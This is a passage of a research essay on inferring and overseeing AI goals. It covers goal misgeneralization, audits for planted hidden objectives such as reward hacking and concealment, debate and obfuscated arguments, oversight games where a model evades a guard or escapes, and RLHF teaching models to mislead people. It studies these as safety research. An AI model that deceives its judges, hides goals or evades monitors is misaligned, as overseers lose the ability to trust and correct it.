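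An AI might try to learn these values by showing someone pictures of possible futures and asking for a ranking. In Wentworth's example, one future contains a genocide in a country that the pictures barely show, so the person doesn't notice it and ranks that future as highly as the rest. If the pictures of another future include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks it low. From these answers, the AI could learn that people want to keep genocides out of the news.

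Even an AI that wants to satisfy a person's values faces a dilemma. It could plan with the person's world model, where those values are well defined, but that model may predict badly. Or it could plan with its own, more accurate model, but the things the person values may not exist in it. Wentworth, however, thinks even an AI with a radically different world model could recognize concepts such as "tree".

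The dispute over natural concepts therefore matters for goals. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers an extreme case in which nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into an AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. The AI then couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would use its own concept of "human" and might replace us with something that fits that concept and needs fewer resources.

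Wentworth thinks this case is possible but unlikely. But even an AI with the right concept of "human" could pursue a goal that refers to a different concept, much as a lawyer can know what both parties meant by a contract and still argue from its wording.

### The same behaviour, different goals

Training, rather than a hand-written utility function, shapes how most modern AI systems behave. People then have to work out what goals a system has acquired, if any, and they could start by watching what it does.

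Suppose a chess player leaves their queen where the opponent can take it. The player may want to win and believe that taking the queen leads into a trap, or may want to lose and believe there is no trap. The move fits both explanations, each of which pairs a goal with a world model.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that the problem remains even if the observer knows how the environment works and assumes the agent acts perfectly. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a function that gives every state the same reward makes every behaviour optimal.

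Real agents also make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both an agent's goal and how well the agent pursues it. The chess player could be a competent player who wants to win. But the same moves also fit a perfectly rational player whose only goal is to make exactly those moves, or a perfectly irrational player who wants the opposite and always picks the worst way to get it. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because odd explanations like these can be about as simple as the sensible one.

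People can infer each other's goals because they start with good assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make. They have no comparable assumptions about a neural network. Richens and colleagues' method for extracting a world model from an agent's choices doesn't solve this problem, because it works only if the observer sets the goal.

Some goals may not show in behaviour. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of caring about strangers whose lives a person can never affect. Someone who cares about them and someone who doesn't will make the same choices, even if both are ideally rational.

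### A coin, a corner and a bunch of keys

A system can acquire the wrong goal even if its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

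Someone who looked only at the agent's success rate could easily have missed the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues use a formula that shows why training couldn't separate the two goals. Write τ for the agent's behaviour and *R* for a goal that might explain it. Then

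*P*(*R* | τ) ∝ *P*(τ | *R*) × *P*(*R*)

The observer starts with a probability for each goal and multiplies it by how likely the behaviour would be if the agent had that goal. As long as the coin is at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" make the same behaviour equally likely, so even a million successful levels would not help the observer tell them apart.

Moving the coin changes this quickly. Suppose an agent that wants the coin would get it in 95% of the new levels, and an agent that ignores it would run into it by accident in 55%. The second agent would then miss the coin nine times as often (45% against 5%), so a single miss multiplies the odds that the agent's goal is "go right" by nine.

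The researchers found similar failures in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to look for the colour. A third was rewarded for opening chests with keys, which were scarce during training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It seemed to value keys for their own sake.

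More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

But these tests and remedies were possible because the researchers knew which two things to separate. They moved the coin because they suspected the agent might be tracking the end of the level. If the agent had been tracking something in M minus H, they wouldn't have known what to move. Random changes to the game might have revealed that something was wrong, but not what the agent was pursuing instead. The formula above has the same limitation, because it compares only the goals that the observer has included, and no amount of evidence can raise a goal's probability if it started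 at zero.

Looking for a single goal may also be a mistake. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

### Finding goals inside small networks

Researchers can also look for a goal inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in the top right part of mazes. They found 11 channels that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activity that roughly follows the layout of the maze. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went. In some mazes, however, the network steered the mouse toward the top right corner instead of the cheese.

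An agent's plans can also be found in its internal activity. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban. They trained probes on the agent's activity to predict, for each square, the direction in which it would later push a box off that square. The probes could detect a developing plan before the agent moved. When the researchers wrote a different plan into the activity, the agent often followed it.

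These interventions are better evidence than behaviour alone, and in principle they would also work for an unfamiliar goal. Someone with no concept of cheese could still discover that changing certain channels sends the mouse to a different part of the maze. They would have found something that functions as a goal, but they would not be able to interpret it.

Both teams knew the games, so they knew what to look for and could label the position of the cheese or the direction of each push. Both networks are also tiny compared with a modern language model.

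### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers have tested methods for larger models by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit of this kind by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Four teams examined a language model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend. Three of the teams found the objective.

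People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated it. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of a language model. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. They planted each behaviour with example conversations in some models and with documents describing it in others. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total. An AI auditor investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

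The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool uses another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which pushed the model's activity towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

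On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, which may be closer to how a real system would acquire a goal than training on a description of it.

The auditor often had good evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests it could see. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming problems, but the auditor then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with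 thinking of the right one.

This is a bad sign for detecting goals in M minus H, because the auditor missed behaviours that anyone could describe in a sentence. In at least one case, it substituted a similar but more familiar idea. If no human concept fits a goal, an auditor would have no correct description to find, and there would probably be many familiar descriptions that were nearly right.

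Planted goals may also be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this sort of training changes only a small, readable part of a network, whereas a goal from ordinary training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) leaves open whether tools that help with planted behaviours would also help with naturally occurring ones.

These audits therefore provide little evidence about unfamiliar goals. The researchers had to state every planted goal in human terms because they scored each guess against a written description. A more relevant audit might plant a goal that refers to an unexplained feature of another network, such as a preference for whichever protein design activates that feature most strongly. Nobody could write the answer down in advance, so to show that they had found the goal, auditors would have to predict correctly which designs the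 model would choose.

### Whether the list of dangerous traits is complete

Developers test AI systems for traits such as deception, power seeking and self-preservation. Pierucci and colleagues worry that this list may be incomplete because people can only test for traits they have thought of, a problem they call "construct completeness". A system's actions might depend on an internal variable that combines oversight, available tools and progress on a task in a way that no trait on the list captures. The system could seem to be preserving itself in every test but behave differently elsewhere, just as the CoinRun agent seemed to be pursuing the coin.

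Pierucci and colleagues also point out that a utility function fitted to a model's choices can summarize those choices without identifying what inside the model produces them. A researcher might call a model's consistent preferences altruistic when the model is using a different distinction that happens to rank the outcomes the same way.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, seems to be several traits under one name. Developers worry about it because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. According to studies that Pierucci and colleagues cite, three things can vary partly independently: whether a model recognizes a test, whether it changes its behaviour as a result, and whether it has an internal representation of the test that researchers can steer. A single score for evaluation awareness could therefore miss the part that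 affects behaviour. People can describe each part, though, so this is evidence that existing categories are too coarse, not that some dangers are beyond description.

One reply to this worry is that even an agent with an incomprehensible goal would need familiar means. Langosco and colleagues note that systems pursuing a misaligned goal may tend to seek power and deceive their operators because this helps them achieve it. A diamond maximizer would want energy and equipment, and would resist being switched off because it could then make no more diamonds. An agent whose goal nobody could state would often want the same things. Tests for power seeking and deception could therefore detect such an agent even if nobody understood its goal.

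A goal also has effects that people can see. Someone who knew nothing about cheese or corners could watch the mouse in a hundred mazes and notice that it usually ended up in the same place. Pierucci and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they consider the familiar categories indispensable and want to add to them.

The reply works best for ambitious goals that require many resources. Suppose a system designs medicines and, whenever two candidates seem equally good, picks the one that has more of some property that chemists have no concept of. It needs no extra power to do this and has no reason to deceive anyone, so tests for dangerous traits would find nothing. Chemists could examine every medicine it designed and still not notice a pattern in its choices.

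## Predicting and judging what such a system does

Chemists who can't see a pattern in the medicines a system proposes still have to decide whether to make them. Similarly, people will often have to approve or reject a superhuman system's plans that they only partly understand. How well they judge these plans will depend on what they can predict, and a plan's outcome is often much easier to predict than its steps.

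### Knowing who will win

Chess players have a formula for this. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the ratings *R*_A and *R*_B of two opponents predict player A's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A's rating is 400 points higher, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. The weaker player can expect to lose most of the games but can't predict which moves will beat them, because anyone who could reliably predict the stronger player's moves could play equally well.

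*Vingean uncertainty* describes this combination of growing doubt about an agent's actions and growing confidence about the outcome. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind far greater than his own. His editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

A thought experiment separates predicting a program's moves from predicting whether it will win. At every turn, an observer estimates the probability of each legal move by Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If the observer typically gives Deep Blue's actual move a 30% chance, RandomBlue has about six chances in a million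 of matching Deep Blue ten times in a row.

The observer should also react differently to surprises. An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably means the observer missed something. But this depends on the program being good at the task. KataGo's undefended rings of stones, for example, were mistakes. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system can be unpredictable because it searches among options that people find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are.

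Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. This claim needs qualifying for very simple games such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best moves and no program can surprise them by playing better. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the point to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone with a copy of a chess program can run it and see what it does. However, a copy isn't enough to predict how a plan will unfold in the real world, because the program's later actions depend on events that nobody has observed yet.

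### When nobody knows the goal

We can predict that Deep Blue will win only if we know that it is trying to. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn but is confident that he will arrive. To be confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. If he is wrong about what the friend wants, the friend's skill makes it more likely that he will end up somewhere else.

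People can predict some of what a system will do without knowing its goal. One example is the chess program that aims for an arrangement of pieces outside human concepts. Its opponent can't predict the arrangement, but can predict that the program will avoid an early checkmate, which would end the game before the arrangement appeared. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. They might recognize cables that carry power efficiently and conclude that somebody designed the machine well, without knowing what the power is for. But knowing that the machine needs power would barely help them judge whether they should want it to succeed.

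A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* suggests looking for results that stay constant while a system's actions vary. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, though nobody can predict when the heating will come on without considering the weather. An observer who couldn't see inside the thermostat could still tell from the steady temperature that something was controlling it. The same test could reveal a machine's goal, but only to an observer who measures the right thing. Someone with no concept of temperature would just see a heater switching on and off at odd times. If a goal refers to something in M minus H (the concepts that only the machine has), people may be in the same position, and even years of records may not include the quantity that stays constant.

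They can still record the things they do care about, and see how those change when the system acts.

### Judging by results

People already judge chess programs this way. It works because everyone can see who won, a lost game does no lasting harm, and winning is what the players want. Many decisions that people might hand to a superhuman system lack at least one of these features.

The result of a system's actions may not be visible. If a thief steals a diamond and leaves a perfect fake in front of the camera, the footage looks just as the owners hoped it would. A result can also appear too late to help, as when a medicine causes harm after 20 years.

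Even a visible result may be the wrong one to measure. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because such heartbeats were a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, so the treatment looked successful if judged by heart recordings alone. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

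People learn from results by allowing some failures, so it matters whether those failures can be reversed. If a system has never failed in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 successes in a row. Such a test is easy to run in chess but impossible for a decision that a government makes only once. The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the trials. For example, no number of trials with the coin in its usual place would have shown that the CoinRun agent had not learned to seek the coin.

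### Checking the plan step by step

People who can't wait for results can inspect the plan beforehand. They need to follow each part of it, but they don't need to be able to invent it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman describes the hope behind much of this work, which is that whenever people rely on an answer, its justification should eventually lead back to something a person fully understood. They would then be using the system as a tool and would hardly have to defer to it.

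This requires a plan that splits into parts people can judge, and AlphaZero's queen retreat shows how that can fail. Any beginner can confirm that each move is legal and see where the pieces end up, but it is hard to judge whether the final position is better for White, because no individual move establishes that. A grandmaster understood every step and still rejected the plan.

Long arguments are also hard to judge because small chances of error at each step add up. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano mapped honest arguments for the answers to some physics problems. One argument already had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a part to favour the right side, which they thought was probably too much to ask. If an argument depends on 30 steps, and a person has an independent 99% chance of being right about each,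 the chance of being right about all of them is about 74%.

The argument may also be far longer for people than for the system that found it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but too long to write out in a form people can judge. Barnes and Christiano describe the same problem between experts and laypeople. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to produce, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts shorten the reasoning, and the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than a proof from simpler principles.

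Park proposes requiring systems that do consequential reasoning to state their most important claims in a form that a program can check, as Lean checks proofs, so that people don't have to rely on fluent explanations. He acknowledges that a valid proof can still start from false premises or serve the wrong objective. For example, a proof that a bridge design minimizes cost under a list of safety constraints would not show that the bridge is safe if the list left out wind.

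### Debate between two systems

If an argument is too long for a person to check, a second AI could look for mistakes in it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In their proposal, two systems argue for opposing answers, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner.

An example shows why this could save the judge a lot of work. Alice claims to know the total of a list of 1,048,576 numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. She splits the list into halves and states a subtotal for each. If her total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

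In principle, the same method could work for an argument that uses concepts the judge lacks, as long as every disputed step eventually leads to something the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano explain that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could supervise answers to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomical amount of time.

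Real debaters aren't perfect, though, and Bob can only win if he can find the wrong half.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters and fixed several problems with the rules. For example, they let debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent, who couldn't change the meaning of a vague claim to suit later arguments. They found no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody, including that debater, could locate.

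One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Alice dishonestly claims that it is prime. She says it has no prime factor below some number *X*, and none above *X* except itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could find the factors. Alice can keep dividing the range in this way, and Bob has to guess at each step.

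Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a careful judge, because it looks so different from an honest argument. They worry more about ordinary questions. For every physics problem they studied, they believed that someone could construct a dishonest argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. To do this, a debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeats this many times. A debater defending a wrong answer will end up with many plausible claims, many of them false, and won't need to know which ones.

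The judge then sees almost the same thing in both cases. Alice says the argument is sound, and Bob says it contains a mistake but he doesn't know where. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every such argument either, because some true conclusions are supported only by long, fragile arguments.

This matters particularly for unfamiliar concepts. A system might use a concept that people lack to identify a bad plan, but have to argue against the plan in human terms. If the human version of the argument is structured very differently from the system's own reasoning, the concept may not help the system find the false step.

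### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she wins points according to how wrong he was.

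Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that one of them is false. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Hiding the flaw from everybody therefore no longer helps her. (The full protocol repeats this over several levels and also rewards her for exposing contradictions between Bob's estimates at different levels.)

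A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all ten claims are true, he can still give each one a 90% chance of being true and insist that one must be false. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each claim, so Alice gains little by correcting him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the honest argument is *stable*. This means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. The argument above is not very stable, since a 10% chance of error in each part was enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10. Their example of a more stable argument claims that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change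 the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

The difference grows with each level. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for the drug argument and 100,000 for the fragile one.

The protocol also requires that the honest system know the answer to every question in at least one stable breakdown of the problem, and that people judge the last questions correctly. If no stable argument exists, the protocol tends to reject a true conclusion, which is safer than accepting a false one. It is poorly suited to mathematical proofs because one false step can invalidate a proof, so the paper suggests leaving those to proof checkers.

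This is a theoretical advance, but far from a working method. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists who needs only moderately more computing than Alice, but "moderately" includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims per round, or about a billion for ten claims. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training would have to find him another way. The guarantee covers average performance, so individual debates can still go wrong. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three co-authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

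For concepts in M minus H, the assumption about the honest system seems the most doubtful. It requires an argument that the system can follow through every step to questions people can answer. If a concept is useful only because of thousands of small regularities in the data, there may be no such argument.

Experiments with language models give some support to simpler kinds of debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the debating models had read. People answered 88% correctly after a debate and 60% without one. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, reports mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. The judges in these experiments mostly lacked information, which a quotation can supply,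 and nobody seems to have tested debate with judges who lacked a concept.

### Training for solutions people can follow

Another approach is to train a system to produce solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small "verifier" model to recognize correct solutions, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would fool it.

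As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions. This is encouraging because the training had used only the small verifier, not people. But the same people got worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky model's solutions, so the method also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

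Later work suggests that systems drift away from readable reasoning when nothing prevents it. Arun Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) that several models trained to reason at length wrote partly unreadable notes before giving fully readable answers. The models did worse when they had to continue from only the readable parts, so the unreadable parts were apparently useful to them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to turn its solutions into a form that is easier to check.

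This second model is a translator and has the same weakness as the translators discussed earlier. The verifier rewards it for convincing reasoning that leads to the right answer, which may not be the reasoning the first model used. This doesn't matter for a mathematics problem, because any valid proof will do. But when a plan's dangers lie in the reasons behind it, a clear argument that played no part in choosing the plan could mislead people.

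### How oversight scales

All these methods rely on a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly such supervision fails as the gap between the two widens. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading its oversight. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

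They then estimated the results of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which goes on to check a stronger one still. This can work better than one large jump, but every link has to hold. Four links that each succeed 85% of the time all succeed only 52% of the time. With the best number of links for each game, a total gap of 400 points in general ability gave these estimates:

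| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge would get 50% by tossing a coin. The other three figures are close to the 9% that the chess formula gives a player 400 points weaker. This may be a coincidence, since a gap in general ability needn't produce the same gap in a particular game.

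The trends differ in ways that could help people design better oversight. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more from extra ability than the defender did. This was because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid their flaws better.

Engels and colleagues point out that safety rules for other dangerous technologies use numbers, such as fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flying. By that standard, even a 90% success rate for AI oversight would be terrible. If every new generation of AI needed its own round of oversight, and each round had a 10% chance of permanent failure, people would probably have lost control by the seventh generation, since the chance of seven successes in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

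These estimates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for nested chains from curves fitted to single games, without running the chains themselves. The models were from 2025 or earlier and were instructed to deceive. In Wargames, another model judged whether the AI had escaped, and a convincing story about an escape is much easier to produce than an actual escape. The study's method for measuring the problem is more useful than its estimates. People can also state the goal and outcome of all four games, so the study doesn't test the added difficulty of a Guard who lacks the concepts to recognize what went wrong.

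### What human approval is worth

Debate, step-by-step checking and most AI training rely at some point on a person saying that an answer looks right. That approval is evidence that the answer is right only if people are more likely to approve right answers than wrong ones.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, can weaken this evidence. They gave people a few minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, and a probing method that can detect deliberately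 planted deception did not work here.

Approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right when people accept more wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and people accept 90% of those. If they also accept 40% of the wrong answers, an accepted answer has a 69% chance of being right. If they accept 64% of the wrong answers, the chance falls to 58%, which is not much better than the 50% chance before anyone checked.

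Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study measured persuasion, not deception, so it doesn't show that AI can persuade people of any claim. But the results make it harder to treat agreement with a superhuman system as a sign that the system is right, because its persuasive skill could explain the agreement just as well.

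Persuasion seems to be less of a problem when two systems argue against each other. Khan and colleagues found that making their debaters more persuasive helped judges reach the right answer, presumably because the true side was easier to argue for. Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after talking to one. This advantage may not extend to unfamiliar concepts, because the truth is easier to argue for when the judge can recognize good evidence for it. A false claim in ordinary words might well beat a true one that depends on a concept the judge doesn't know.

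### Trust without understanding

If no method of checking works well enough, people could decide to rely on a system's results anyway. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) warns against doing this in science, imagining theories that predict experiments extremely accurately but that nobody can understand. Scientists use their understanding of a theory to find its errors, extend it to new problems by analogy, and recognize when it no longer applies. Without that understanding, they might need AI to explain its theories to them, and Jeannot sees no obvious way out of this dependence.

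Park makes a similar argument about public decisions. He warns that a system may be right so often that an institution can't do without it, even though nobody can say what it was optimizing or what evidence it ignored.

Others reply that people have always relied on things they don't understand. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often have to do so. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is patchy, careful evidence that a treatment works can matter more than an explanation of why. The heart drugs support his view, because doctors had a sensible explanation of why those drugs should save lives, and it took a trial to show that they didn't.

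Asimov Press takes a position between the two. It accepts that breakthroughs may require some loss of understanding and doesn't want research to slow down. But it argues that people must understand a discovery at least well enough to act on it, because the discovery has to pass through laboratories, regulators and clinics before it can help anyone. It proposes systems built to explain other systems' findings. It also notes that the diabetes drug metformin came from a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials.

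That history seems to be the important difference. Metformin met the conditions for judging by results because researchers could compare it with alternatives and regulators could have withdrawn it. An AI that designs one drug can also meet them, since people can test the drug without understanding the AI. But an AI that makes a new plan for each situation cannot, because each plan is in effect an untested drug, and people know only how its earlier plans turned out.
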